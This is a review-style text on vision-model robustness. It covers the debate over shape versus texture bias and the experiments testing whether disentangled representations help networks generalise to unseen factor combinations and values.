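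DomainBed used networks pretrained on ImageNet for all but the two digit datasets. By 2025, researchers were comparing encoders trained on far more images, and these encoders' scores on altered images often differed by more than ten points. If mixing styles improves a ResNet-18, that is weak evidence that it would also improve one of these encoders.

### Separating shape bias from augmentation

Stylised training makes texture uninformative and also shows the network far more varied images. To separate these effects, Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on edge maps, which keep an object's contours and remove its texture without adding variety of style. They also stylised the edge maps and blended the results with the original photographs. All the networks also trained on photographs, and all reached about 87% accuracy on clean images from 20 ImageNet classes.

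The table gives the number of decisions that followed shape or texture on 100 cue-conflict images, and the average accuracy under the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

| Training images, besides photographs | Shape | Texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
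| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape decisions and slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network had the second-lowest number of shape decisions. Across the six networks, the correlation between shape decisions and accuracy is about −0.04, though six networks are too few for a precise estimate. Stylising the training images raised accuracy on corrupted images by 13 points for photographs and 10 for edge maps. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

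The experiment shows that raising shape bias is not enough for robustness. A better way of representing shape could still help, because noise and blur also damage edges, and a network that learned shape from clean edge maps may be especially sensitive to that damage.

In a further test, they froze all the filters of a trained network and adjusted only the scale and shift applied to each channel after normalisation. Adjusting these on blurred images raised accuracy on blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on stylised images raised the number of shape decisions from 63 to 130 out of 400. Each adjustment used the same kind of distortion as the test, so the method does not protect against unknown distortions. But the frozen filters must already have responded to shape and to features that survive blur, and later layers had given these responses too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues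 found the same when classifying birds against different backgrounds.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They object that the texture in a cue-conflict image brings colours and pieces of outline with it, and that it takes up more space than the shape because it fills the background as well as the object. They also suspect that the silhouette icons people clicked on encouraged them to answer by shape.

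Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut images into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global or local shape. They applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges to weaken texture, and converted the images to greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people viewed 800 images from 16 categories, each for a fifth of a second, and chose the category from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of that on the unaltered images.

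| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ViT, DeiT and CLIP are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between every pair of patches. CLIP was trained to match images to captions.

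The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. But the smaller loss from smoothing doesn't prove that texture matters less, because smoothing was the gentler manipulation. By the researchers' own measures, it left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that neither manipulation fully removes its target and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

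The comparison with people avoids this problem because people and networks saw the same images. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by 2.1% and the basic ResNet-50's by 20.5%, so the network still depended on fine texture much more than people did.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture and what counts as shape. A 6 × 6 shuffle cuts an image into pieces about 37 pixels wide, small enough to break up an ear or a wheel, and Burgert and colleagues describe this as destroying local shape. Geirhos and colleagues allowed a texture to contain small shapes, and some of their texture images showed one object repeated many times, such as a crowd of bottles. Both sets of results fit a network that depends on small-scale detail, whether that detail is called texture or local shape.

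The clearest new result is that a modern training procedure raised the same ResNet-50 from 27.6% to 61.8% on the fine shuffle. Smoothing hurt networks trained on satellite images much more than those trained on everyday photographs, and most networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. Training a satellite or medical classifier to ignore texture or colour could remove the evidence it needs.

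### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a direct test of whether a network can use the arrangement of an object's parts. Neither shape bias nor the shuffling test measures this directly. In one pair of images, the same 16 square pieces, produced by an image generator, form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The test has 72 such pairs, made from nine kinds of animal. A network scores a point only if it names both images in a pair correctly, which would happen by guessing about once in 81 pairs.

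Both images contain the same pieces, so a network can't raise its score just by ignoring texture. A network could in principle find the answer from features at the joins between pieces, but networks limited to small patches got at most 5.5% of the pairs right.

ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 17. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size and about the same ImageNet accuracy but trained on images and captions, solved 56. One version of DINOv2, which is trained on images without labels or captions, solved 44. Its score dropped sharply when Doshi and colleagues let its middle layers exchange information only between neighbouring patches, but changed little when they limited the exchange to distant patches.

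Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but hardly changed this score, and adversarial training hardly changed it either. An analysis of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images suggested that its decisions still depended on small, texture-rich fragments. The researchers also removed the conflicting texture from the background of cue-conflict images. Shape bias then rose across their 86 networks by about as much as stylised training raises it on the original images. This supports Burgert and colleagues' objection that the background makes the networks' preference for texture look stronger than it is.

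The anagram score correlated with robustness more strongly than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy under noise was 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias, and its correlation with reliance on the object rather than the background was 0.76, against 0.32. But the networks compared also differed in design, training data and objective, any of which could improve both the anagram score and robustness. Nobody has yet raised the anagram score while holding the rest of the training fixed, as Mummadi and colleagues did with shape bias. The anagrams also look like paintings, so networks that saw more art in training may have had an advantage.

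### People and networks on distorted images

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that standard networks lost accuracy under distortion much faster than people. The best networks in the 2025 comparisons had closed most of that gap. On the 6 × 6 shuffle, the figures from Burgert and colleagues imply that CLIP classified about 71% of the images correctly and people about 74%. The basic ResNet-50 classified 26% correctly. On the anagrams, the highest-scoring networks also approached human accuracy.

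Burgert and colleagues suggest that CLIP resembles people because its training captions direct it towards what an image is about rather than its surface detail. But captions can have played only a small role on the shuffled images, since DeiT reached 73.0% without them and CLIP reached 75.8%. DINOv2's result on the anagrams also suggests that captions play a small role. Doshi and colleagues credit training objectives that require a consistent description of the whole image, with or without language. The amount of training data is a rival explanation, since CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 all learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. ResNet-50 improved through a better training procedure alone, although Burgert and colleagues note that some modern augmentations resemble the distortions in their test.

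People saw each image in this test for a fifth of a second before a noise pattern cut off further processing, so they might do better with more time. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that networks and people make the same mistakes. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even robust networks failed on different images from those people got wrong.

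## Tests on unseen combinations and unseen factor values

Rendered datasets record every factor, so researchers can remove chosen combinations from the training set and measure how well a network performs on the missing images. They can also test whether disentanglement helps by comparing networks whose codes separate the factors to different degrees. Some of these studies report a clear benefit, while others report none.

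### No squares on the right

In Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, the main dataset is dSprites, whose simple shapes vary in kind, size, rotation and horizontal and vertical position. The researchers trained autoencoders on three reduced versions of it:

- **One small cell missing.** They divided each of the five factors into three ranges, which gives 3⁵ = 243 cells, and removed one of them: small ellipses in one corner, within a certain range of rotations.
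- **A whole range of combinations missing.** They removed every square from the right half of the image, about a sixth of the dataset. The models still saw squares on the left, and ellipses and hearts on the right.
- **Values missing.** They removed every shape from the right half.

The first two versions test unseen combinations and the third tests unseen values. A standard VAE, two β-VAEs and three FactorVAEs each had to reconstruct the held-out images. Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder alone on the true factor values, which amount to a perfectly disentangled code.

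Every model could redraw the small cell, but none could redraw squares on the right or shapes at unseen positions. A higher disentanglement score made no difference. The decoder with the perfect code had a lower error than the others, but it also failed to draw squares on the right. The results were the same on Shapes3D, where the missing combinations were pill-shaped objects in half of the hues.

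Disentanglement did affect the kind of mistake the models made. Given a square on the right, the entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones kept the position but replaced the square with the most similar shape they had seen there.

Training a model to redraw an image may do little to make it learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues designed a second task. The model receives two images and an instruction naming one factor, and must redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second. For example, it might keep the first image's position and size but use the second image's shape. This task led to highly disentangled codes but did not improve generalisation. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

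| Missing from training | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small cell | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| A range of values | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

A model can succeed on the small cell without recombining anything, because the training set still contains ellipses in the same corner that are slightly larger or turned a little further, and the model can interpolate from these. Montero and colleagues think this is how both the entangled and the disentangled models succeeded.

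### Encoder or decoder

An autoencoder that fails to reconstruct a square on the right may have encoded it wrongly, or encoded it correctly but decoded it wrongly. A classifier uses only the encoder, so a fault in the decoder would not affect recognition. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, therefore examined the encoder's output.

They used the two-image task again and focused on models with high disentanglement scores, typically above 0.95. They removed squares on the right from dSprites, and pills in half of the hues from Shapes3D. From MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm holding an object, they removed cylinders at half of the arm's angles. For each factor, they found the entry of the code that followed it most closely, then plotted the codes of the removed images.

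The codes of the images left out of training shifted so far that they overlapped with those of combinations seen in training. If the codes had stayed disentangled, a square on the right would have had the usual shape entry for a square and the usual position entry for the right-hand side. On MPI3D the shift was smaller, but the codes were more scattered than those of familiar images. A high disentanglement score on the training combinations therefore doesn't show that a code will stay disentangled on new ones.

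Two further tests ruled out the decoder as the sole cause. In the first, Montero and colleagues removed the decoder and trained encoders directly on the true factor values, so that each output had to represent one factor. In the second, they trained a complete model on all the images, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder without the held-out combinations. Both kinds of encoder failed on the held-out combinations.

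*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports a similar failure for classifiers. They had to identify the shape and size of objects in unseen combinations of the two, using codes from several disentanglement methods. Averaged over five to eight combinations per dataset, accuracy was generally low and often no better than chance. A linear classifier did even worse than a small neural network. According to the paper, this suggests that the neural network hadn't simply learned a false link between shape and size, since a less flexible classifier should then have done better.

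Models handled some unseen combinations correctly. When Montero and colleagues removed all rooms with a warm-coloured floor and a cold-coloured wall from Shapes3D, the models still encoded and redrew the missing rooms correctly. The models also succeeded with cylinders and spheres against a salmon background in MPI3D. In these cases the two factors affect different pixels, whereas shape and position together determine the same pixels. Montero and colleagues call such overlapping factors interactive. On Shapes3D, a model based on symmetry groups likewise succeeded with floor and wall colours but failed with object shape and colour.

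This contrast may explain some earlier successes. Montero and colleagues describe a model called SCAN that drew a room with blue walls, a magenta floor and a white suitcase, a combination absent from its training data. They could not tell how many related combinations its training set had left out. Wall and floor colours also affect different pixels, so the result may be weak evidence about harder cases. The models that passed the tests with floors and walls were all highly disentangled, so those tests don't show that an entangled model would have failed.

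A follow-up, *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), tested Slot Attention, which divides an image into parts and encodes each part separately. The training set left out pills in half of the colours and hearts at half of the rotations. The paper reports some success on this kind of test, although Slot Attention separates objects and does not necessarily separate the properties of a single object.

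### When only the predictor meets something new

In the experiments with missing squares, no part of the system saw the missing images during training. In practice, an encoder often learns from a large and varied set of unlabelled images, and a predictor then learns from a much smaller labelled set, so a test image can be new to the predictor even if the encoder has seen many like it. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested this case separately from the case in which the image is also new to the encoder.

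Their dataset consists of a million simulated images of a robot finger moving a cube in a bowl, along with 1,809 photographs of the real equipment. The seven factors that vary are the finger's three joints and the cube's colour, rotation and two coordinates. Some combinations are physically impossible because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor. The finger also often hides part of the cube. The million images cover about 0.065% of the possible combinations.

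Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single unlabelled images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Only training on pairs produced highly disentangled codes, and 29% of those models scored above 99% on DCI disentanglement. For each code, the researchers then trained predictors to estimate every factor except the cube's colour. Some were boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and others were neural networks.

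The encoders learned from cubes in eight colours. The table shows the predictors' training data and how strongly disentanglement was associated with lower error on the test images.

| New to | Predictor's training images | Test images | Link with disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor only | Red cubes | The seven other colours the encoder had seen | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
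| Predictor only | Four colours | The four other colours the encoder had seen | Strong for trees, mild for neural networks |
| Encoder and predictor | All eight colours | Four new colours | Weaker, but still present for trees |
| Encoder and predictor | All eight colours, simulated | Real photographs | Minor at best |

A small example shows why trees benefit so much from disentangled codes when only the predictor is shifted. Let a be a cube's position, from 0 to 1, and let h be its hue, 0 for red and 1 for blue. A disentangled code is (a, h), and a rotated code is (a + h, a − h). If the predictor trains only on red cubes, h is always 0, so the rotated code is (a, a) and a tree can predict the position from either entry.

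At test time, a blue cube at a = 0.3 has the disentangled code (0.3, 1) and the rotated code (1.3, −0.7). A tree trained on the disentangled code doesn't use the second entry, which never varied in training, and correctly outputs 0.3. A tree that uses only the first entry of the rotated code outputs about 1, the far end of the range, because 1.3 is larger than any value in training. A linear readout of the rotated code, trained from zero weights, would weight the two entries equally because they were identical in training, and would output their average, 0.3. A predictor that can combine entries therefore depends less on having one factor per entry, which fits the milder link that Dittadi and colleagues found for neural networks.

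In both cases the encoder must produce the right code for a blue cube. If blue is new to the encoder too, the encoder might output (0.5, 0.8) instead of (0.3, 1). A predictor that uses the first entry will then be off by 0.2, no matter how well the encoder separated the factors in training.

The four new colours were a fairly easy test for the encoder. Three were shades between red and green and the fourth was blue, and the training set had colours on either side of the gaps they left. Even so, the link with disentanglement was weaker.

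By contrast, adding noise to the encoder's training images clearly reduced errors when the test images fell outside the encoder's training distribution, but had no effect when they fell outside only the predictor's. With noise, the average error for the cube's position in real photographs was below 5% of its range along each axis. The noise included large soft patches of light and dark that imitated the lighting in the real photographs, so part of this gain came from knowing in advance roughly how the images would change.

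The link between disentanglement and lower error is a correlation across models. The disentangled models also predicted the factors better on ordinary test images, so some of their lead under a shift may come from having more usable information in the code. The DCI score is also computed from trees, so it unsurprisingly predicts how well trees do. But when the shift affected only the predictor, the most disentangled models had very low absolute errors, except for the neural networks in one test. At least for this robot, a disentangled code was therefore enough for a predictor to handle colours absent from its training data.

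### Seventeen methods and three kinds of gap

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of methods than the autoencoders discussed above. They compared 17 methods, trained without labels, with weak supervision or with full labels, and trained more than 2,000 models on four datasets. The test images had unseen combinations of factor values, values between those seen in training (interpolation), or values beyond them (extrapolation). They scored the models by R², the share of the variation in a factor that a model's predictions account for.

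The methods had moderate success on artificial datasets such as Shapes3D. They scored lower on more realistic images and in harder tests, and full supervision did not solve the problem. When only one factor was outside its training range, models could still estimate the others fairly well. Montero's disentangled autoencoders also got some factors right and others wrong, usually drawing the wrong shape in the right place.

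Montero and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that the interpolation test also involved unseen combinations and was comparable to removing one small cell from dSprites. A good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can recombine factors freely.

### Training on some pairings of category and viewpoint

The variety of combinations in training may matter more than the method. In *When and how convolutional neural networks generalize to out-of-distribution category–viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify both an object's category and its viewing angle. They trained each network on only some of the pairings and tested it on the rest.

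Networks trained on more pairings did substantially better on pairings left out of training, even when the total number of images was the same. When that total is fixed, it is therefore more useful to cover more pairings with fewer images of each.

The researchers also compared one network that learned both tasks with two separate networks, one for each task. The shared network did better on familiar pairings, but the separate networks did much better on missing ones. Choosing between the designs by their accuracy on familiar pairings would therefore favour the one that does worse on missing pairings.

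Madan and colleagues attribute success on unseen combinations of category and viewpoint to specialised units. Some units respond to a category regardless of viewpoint, and others to a viewpoint regardless of category. This resembles a disentangled code, although nobody trained the networks to have one. But the units may be a by-product of whatever else made the networks generalise.

*On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (2022) gives some further support for using separate networks. In its experiments, networks with several outputs became worse at recombining factors as those outputs shared more layers. Separating the computation is a stronger measure than training a single encoder to produce a separated code, because in a shared network, a layer that learned "car seen from the front" as one pattern can cause errors in both outputs.

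### Faster learning and codes built on symmetry

The clearest evidence that disentanglement helps is in learning speed. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues (2019) used puzzles like Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the rule behind a grid of pictures and choose the missing one. They trained 360 autoencoders, then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the resulting codes. The networks with more disentangled codes learned faster and needed fewer examples.

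Such puzzles may favour a disentangled code more than predicting single factors does, because each rule concerns one factor, such as a colour that stays the same along a row. But faster learning is a different benefit from robustness, and Montero and colleagues noted in 2021 that the gains reported for disentangled codes were mostly in learning speed.

Another approach is to choose a better definition of disentanglement. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, Tonnaer tested codes based on the symmetry definition from Higgins and colleagues. In the linear form of that definition (LSBD), each change to the world must transform its part of the code linearly.

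Tonnaer removed combinations of factors from several datasets and compared a VAE trained for symmetry-based disentanglement with ordinary disentanglement methods. All the methods fit the missing images worse as the gap in the training data grew. The symmetry-based model had some advantage on the Square dataset, but none on the others. On dSprites and Shapes3D, models generalised mainly when little was missing, largely regardless of how disentangled they were, as Montero and colleagues had also found.

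The advantage on one dataset suggests that structure can help when it closely matches how the images vary. The test score was based on the VAE's training objective, so it doesn't show whether a classifier would have benefited.

### How close is the nearest training image?

By 2025, studies had tested unseen combinations with so many different splits that their results were hard to compare. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) propose describing each split by c, the number of relevant factor values that every test image is certain to share with its closest training image.

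Suppose the task is to name an object's shape, size and colour, and the test image shows a small blue cube. If only small blue cubes are missing from training, the training set still includes small blue spheres, small red cubes and large blue cubes. Each shares two of the three values with the test image, so c = 2. If the training set also lacks all other small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects, the closest training image shares only one value, and c = 1. At c = 0, the test image may have no familiar values.

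A network can succeed at c = 2 with an entangled code. For example, it might encode "small cube" as a single pattern, because the training data includes small cubes in other colours. At c = 1 the training data includes no small cubes, so the network has to encode shape and size separately. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore call success at c = 1 disentangled compositional generalisation.

The same reasoning explains the contrast on dSprites. A model that encodes shape and position jointly has still been trained on ellipses in the right corner at other sizes and rotations when only one small cell is missing, but it has no training examples of squares on the right when they are missing from that whole half.

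Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks to label every relevant factor in images from six datasets, including dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. They tested convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks with a separate part for each factor. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right. They kept the number of training images and the number of combinations fixed as c changed, so less training data could not explain a lower score.

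No network generalised properly at c = 0 on any dataset. Almost all were perfect on familiar combinations, and in between, accuracy usually rose with c. On dSprites and Shapes3D, accuracy differed clearly between c = 1 and higher values. So when one paper reports success on unseen combinations and another reports failure, their tests may have differed considerably in difficulty. Camposampiero and colleagues place the tests from Schott and colleagues at the easy end, where a test image differs from its closest training image in a single relevant factor. An extreme split therefore can't explain the failures that Schott and colleagues found.

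Giving every factor its own network adds about 600% to the number of parameters. Camposampiero and colleagues propose Attribute Invariant Networks, which add only 16% and improve accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines. These results support building the separation of factors into a network's structure, but the networks need labels for all the relevant factors.

Newer work has not settled whether disentanglement helps compositional generalisation. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship as unclear and cites several studies that found limited evidence of a benefit. One of them, *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022), compared disentangled codes with codes that networks develop for communication. The 2026 paper focuses on interacting factors because existing methods are known to struggle with them.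 Its method stores each value with the role it plays, such as "yellow" as a colour, so that the network can use one property of an object to look up another.

### Why the results differ

The positive and negative results mostly answer different questions. Dittadi and colleagues tested whether a predictor could still find the cube after its colour changed, and they did not score colour. A representation that encodes colour separately is well suited to that test. Montero and colleagues changed the pairing of shape and position and scored the whole image, including the shape. A model that wrongly drew an ellipse in the right place failed their test, although it would have done well if only position had been scored.

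The two groups also trained their encoders on different ranges of images. The robot encoders were trained on all eight colours with the cube in many positions, so the predictor could rely on their codes. The encoders in Montero's experiments were trained without any squares on the right, and they failed to separate the factors there. Training an encoder on a broad collection of images may therefore give a later predictor much of the benefit expected from disentanglement, as long as new images stay within the range of that collection. For test images outside that range, the degree of disentanglement on familiar images is a poor guide to how well the predictor will perform.

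| Type of shift | Study | What was new at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, few examples | Van Steenkiste and colleagues | New puzzles of the same kind | Disentangled codes led to faster learning |
| Unseen value, predictor only | Dittadi and colleagues | Cube colours familiar to the encoder | Disentanglement went with lower error, especially for trees |
| Unseen value, encoder too | Dittadi and colleagues | Four new cube colours | Weaker link |
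| Unseen value, encoder too | Montero and colleagues, 2021 | Shapes in the empty half of the image | All models failed |
| Unseen value, encoder too | Camposampiero and colleagues | New values of the relevant factors | No network generalised properly |
| Unseen combination, small gap | Montero and colleagues, 2021 | One cell in 243 | All models succeeded, disentangled or not |
| Unseen combination, large gap, same pixels | Montero and colleagues, 2021, and Montero and colleagues, 2022 | Squares on the right, pills in half of the hues | Models failed even with highly disentangled codes |
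| Unseen combination, large gap, different pixels | Montero and colleagues, 2022 | Warm floors with cold walls | Disentangled models succeeded, with no entangled ones for comparison |
| Unseen combination | Madan and colleagues | Missing pairings of category and viewpoint | More varied pairings and separate networks helped |
| Unseen combination, symmetry-based code | Tonnaer | Combinations missing from several datasets | Some advantage on one dataset, none on the others |
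| Combination, interpolation and extrapolation | Schott and colleagues | Held-out factor values and combinations | All 17 methods struggled, most of all on realistic images |
| Simulation to reality | Dittadi and colleagues | Photographs of the real robot | Disentanglement hardly mattered, while noise in training helped |

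## Why separated codes can fail, and what generalisation requires

In the experiments with missing squares, even a decoder trained on the true factor values, which are a perfectly separated code, could not draw a square on the right. The experiments didn't show what went wrong inside the decoder. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, reproduced the failure in a task simple enough to examine layer by layer.

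### Drawing a spot from its coordinates

Their decoder receives two coordinates, x and y, and must draw an N × N pixel greyscale image with one blurred spot at that position. Separate input units carry x and y, so the code is disentangled from the start. In one version, each coordinate is a single number. In another, each coordinate has a row of N units, and the units nearest the right position are active.

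The training images include no spots in a central square, but they do include every value of x and every value of y, so a spot in the centre is an unseen combination. When Liang and colleagues requested a spot there, the networks consistently generated several. This happened with all four input codes they tried, and a fully connected decoder failed in much the same way as a convolutional one.

Suppose the missing region runs from 10 to 18 in both directions, and the requested position is (14, 14). The nearest training images with x = 14 have their spots at y = 9 and y = 19, and the nearest with y = 14 have theirs at x = 9 and x = 19. Adding such images together gives several spots around the edge of the region, each with one correct coordinate. Liang and colleagues found that the decoder D did roughly this:

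D(x, y) ≈ D(x, average y) + D(average x, y)

where "average" means the average of the training inputs for that coordinate. The network in effect retrieves remembered images that match x or y, while a correct drawing requires a spot that matches both.

The same thing happened with a single factor, rotation. A network learned to draw a handwritten 4 at every angle except those between 160° and 200°. For the missing angles, it drew a blend of the 4 at 160° and the 4 at 200°.

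### How the coordinates mix

To find out where the separation breaks down, Liang and colleagues measured it in every layer. Let a be the change in a layer's activity when x increases slightly, and b the change when y increases slightly. Their factorisation score is

1 − |a·b| / (a·a + b·b)

If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the two changes are perpendicular and the score is 1. If b = (1, 1) instead, the score is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. If the two changes are identical, the score is 0.5, the lowest possible value. Averaging over many positions gives a score for the whole layer.

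The score fell with depth, and so did the accuracy of linear readouts for x and y. The decline was mostly gradual but steeper in shallow networks that received each coordinate as a single number, perhaps because they had fewer layers to expand two numbers into an image. The layers also stretched and compressed the space of positions, most of all in the missing region.

The drawing task doesn't require mixing the coordinates. Moving a round spot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular directions, so a perfect decoder would score 1 at its output. But the training images don't constrain the missing region, so a network can fit them all and still mix the coordinates there.

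The mixing may not fully explain the failure. In the experiment with the rotated 4, the network still blended memorised training images, even though its layers showed no significant distortion. Memorisation can therefore cause this kind of failure without much visible distortion.

### Stripes as building blocks

Liang and colleagues found two ways to repair the decoder. The first changes its structure by giving each value of x and each value of y its own N × N grid of weights, so the network has to turn each coordinate into a grid laid out like the final image before combining them. This was not enough alone, so they added two penalties. One encourages each grid to consist of only a few patterns, each formed by multiplying a list of row values by a list of column values. The other discourages variation within those lists.

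With both penalties, the grid for x = 14 contained a clear vertical band that continued through the missing region, and the error on unseen combinations was the lowest of any version. The version without penalties had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on unseen ones. The penalty on variation accounted for most of the improvement, but used alone, it raised the error on familiar positions.

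The second repair leaves the decoder unchanged and adds training images that show one coordinate at a time. The added images are N vertical stripes, one for each value of x, and N horizontal stripes, one for each value of y. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at the requested position, although it had never seen an image that combined two coordinates. When the training data also included some spots from outside the missing region, the network learned to keep only the point where the stripes meet.

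Adding stripes to the training images greatly reduced the data needed to put 90% of the drawings in the right place. With spots alone, the number of training images grew roughly as N³, where N is the image width in pixels, so doubling the width required about eight times as many. With stripes, the network needed 2N stripes and about 7N spots, or about 252 images at a width of 28 pixels, and doubling the width only doubled the total. Stripes alone were enough to pass the test, but the test checked only the position of the darkest pixel, so a cross counted as correct.

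Both repairs depend on knowing the factors in advance and being able to draw each one separately. A stripe shows a horizontal position without a vertical one, but there is no obvious way to draw a square without a size or position. Liang and colleagues call their task a toy and don't claim that the method works everywhere. They leave standard disentanglement datasets to future work.

### Three requirements for a linear readout

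A classifier can avoid the decoder's problem by applying a linear readout directly to the code, which leaves no later layers to mix the factors. But the readout still has to learn the right weights from an incomplete set of combinations. Uselis and colleagues asked what a code must look like for this to work. Their theory assumes that the encoder is fixed, that the readout is linear, and that training has three properties:

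- Divisibility: for every combination of factor values, the readout assigns some region of the code space to that combination.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations classifies all the others correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

The paper's main theorem covers k factors with two values each, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. It allows two kinds of training set. The first is any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, one more than half. Any such set must contain, for every factor, at least one pair of images that differ only in that factor. The second kind consists of one starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors, the first kind contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second only 11. With two factors, both have three of the four.

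Under these conditions, each factor value must contribute a fixed vector to the code, and the code must be the sum of these vectors. For shape and colour,

z = u(shape) + v(colour)

The step from one shape to the other must also be perpendicular to the step from one colour to the other, and the same holds for every pair of factors. Neuroscientists look for a similar arrangement in visual cortex.

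The theorem doesn't require each factor to have its own entry. The rotated code for squares and circles, (shape + colour, shape − colour), has the required form, but the mixed code, (shape × colour, colour), does not. So the loosest definition of disentanglement is the relevant one for this kind of generalisation. The code needs at least as many entries as there are factors, however many values each factor has.

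### A two-by-two case

Suppose the training set contains red squares, blue squares and red circles, but no blue circles. The table gives three possible codes.

| Image | Perpendicular sum | With an interaction | Sum with slanted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Blue circle | (2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (4, 1) |

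If a straight boundary can separate two classes, ordinary training of a linear classifier eventually places the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between them. In the first code, the colour readout separates (2, 0) from (0, 0) and (0, 2), so it classifies an input as blue when the first entry is above 1. The shape readout classifies an input as a circle when the second entry is above 1. If the code is a sum, the unseen blue circle is at (2, 0) + (0, 2) − (0, 0) = (2, 2), and both readouts classify it correctly.

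The second code is identical on the three training images, so training produces the same two boundaries and perfect fit. But shape and colour interact in the blue circle, and the encoder puts it at (0.5, 0.5). Both entries are below 1, so the readouts classify it as "red" and "square". This problem can't be detected from the training set. The code still contains the right information in a simple form, since a linear readout trained on all four images would put each boundary at 0.25 and make no mistakes.

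The third code is a sum, but its steps are not perpendicular. Changing the colour adds (2, 0) and changing the shape adds (2, 1). If the blue circle is the missing image, both readouts still classify it correctly. If the blue square is missing instead, the colour readout has to separate the blue circle at (4, 1) from the red images at (0, 0) and (2, 1). It puts the boundary where the first entry is 3, so it wrongly classifies the blue square at (2, 0) as red.

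The proof uses the same property of linear training. Each image is the only example of its colour in some permitted training set, so it must lie at the edge of the gap. Stability requires the colour boundary to be the same for every training set, so all red images must lie at one distance from it, and all blue images at the same distance on the other side. The rest of the proof shows that repainting always moves the code by the same vector, and that changing the shape moves it parallel to the colour boundary.

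### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In the setting with two values per factor, Uselis and colleagues prove that a code must be a sum of perpendicular parts to generalise, and that this structure is also sufficient. If a code has this structure, training a linear readout on either kind of permitted set produces correct and stable answers for every combination. The proof takes the code as given, so it doesn't guarantee that training an encoder will produce a code with this structure.

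Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, give sufficient conditions for compositional generalisation, based on how the data are generated. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises them. The model must know the function that combines the components, and this function must be differentiable. Every component value in the test data must have occurred in training. The training examples must also vary enough to reveal what each component contributes; formally, this is a condition on the function's derivatives. For example, if an object always covers the same patch of wall, training cannot reveal the colour of that patch.

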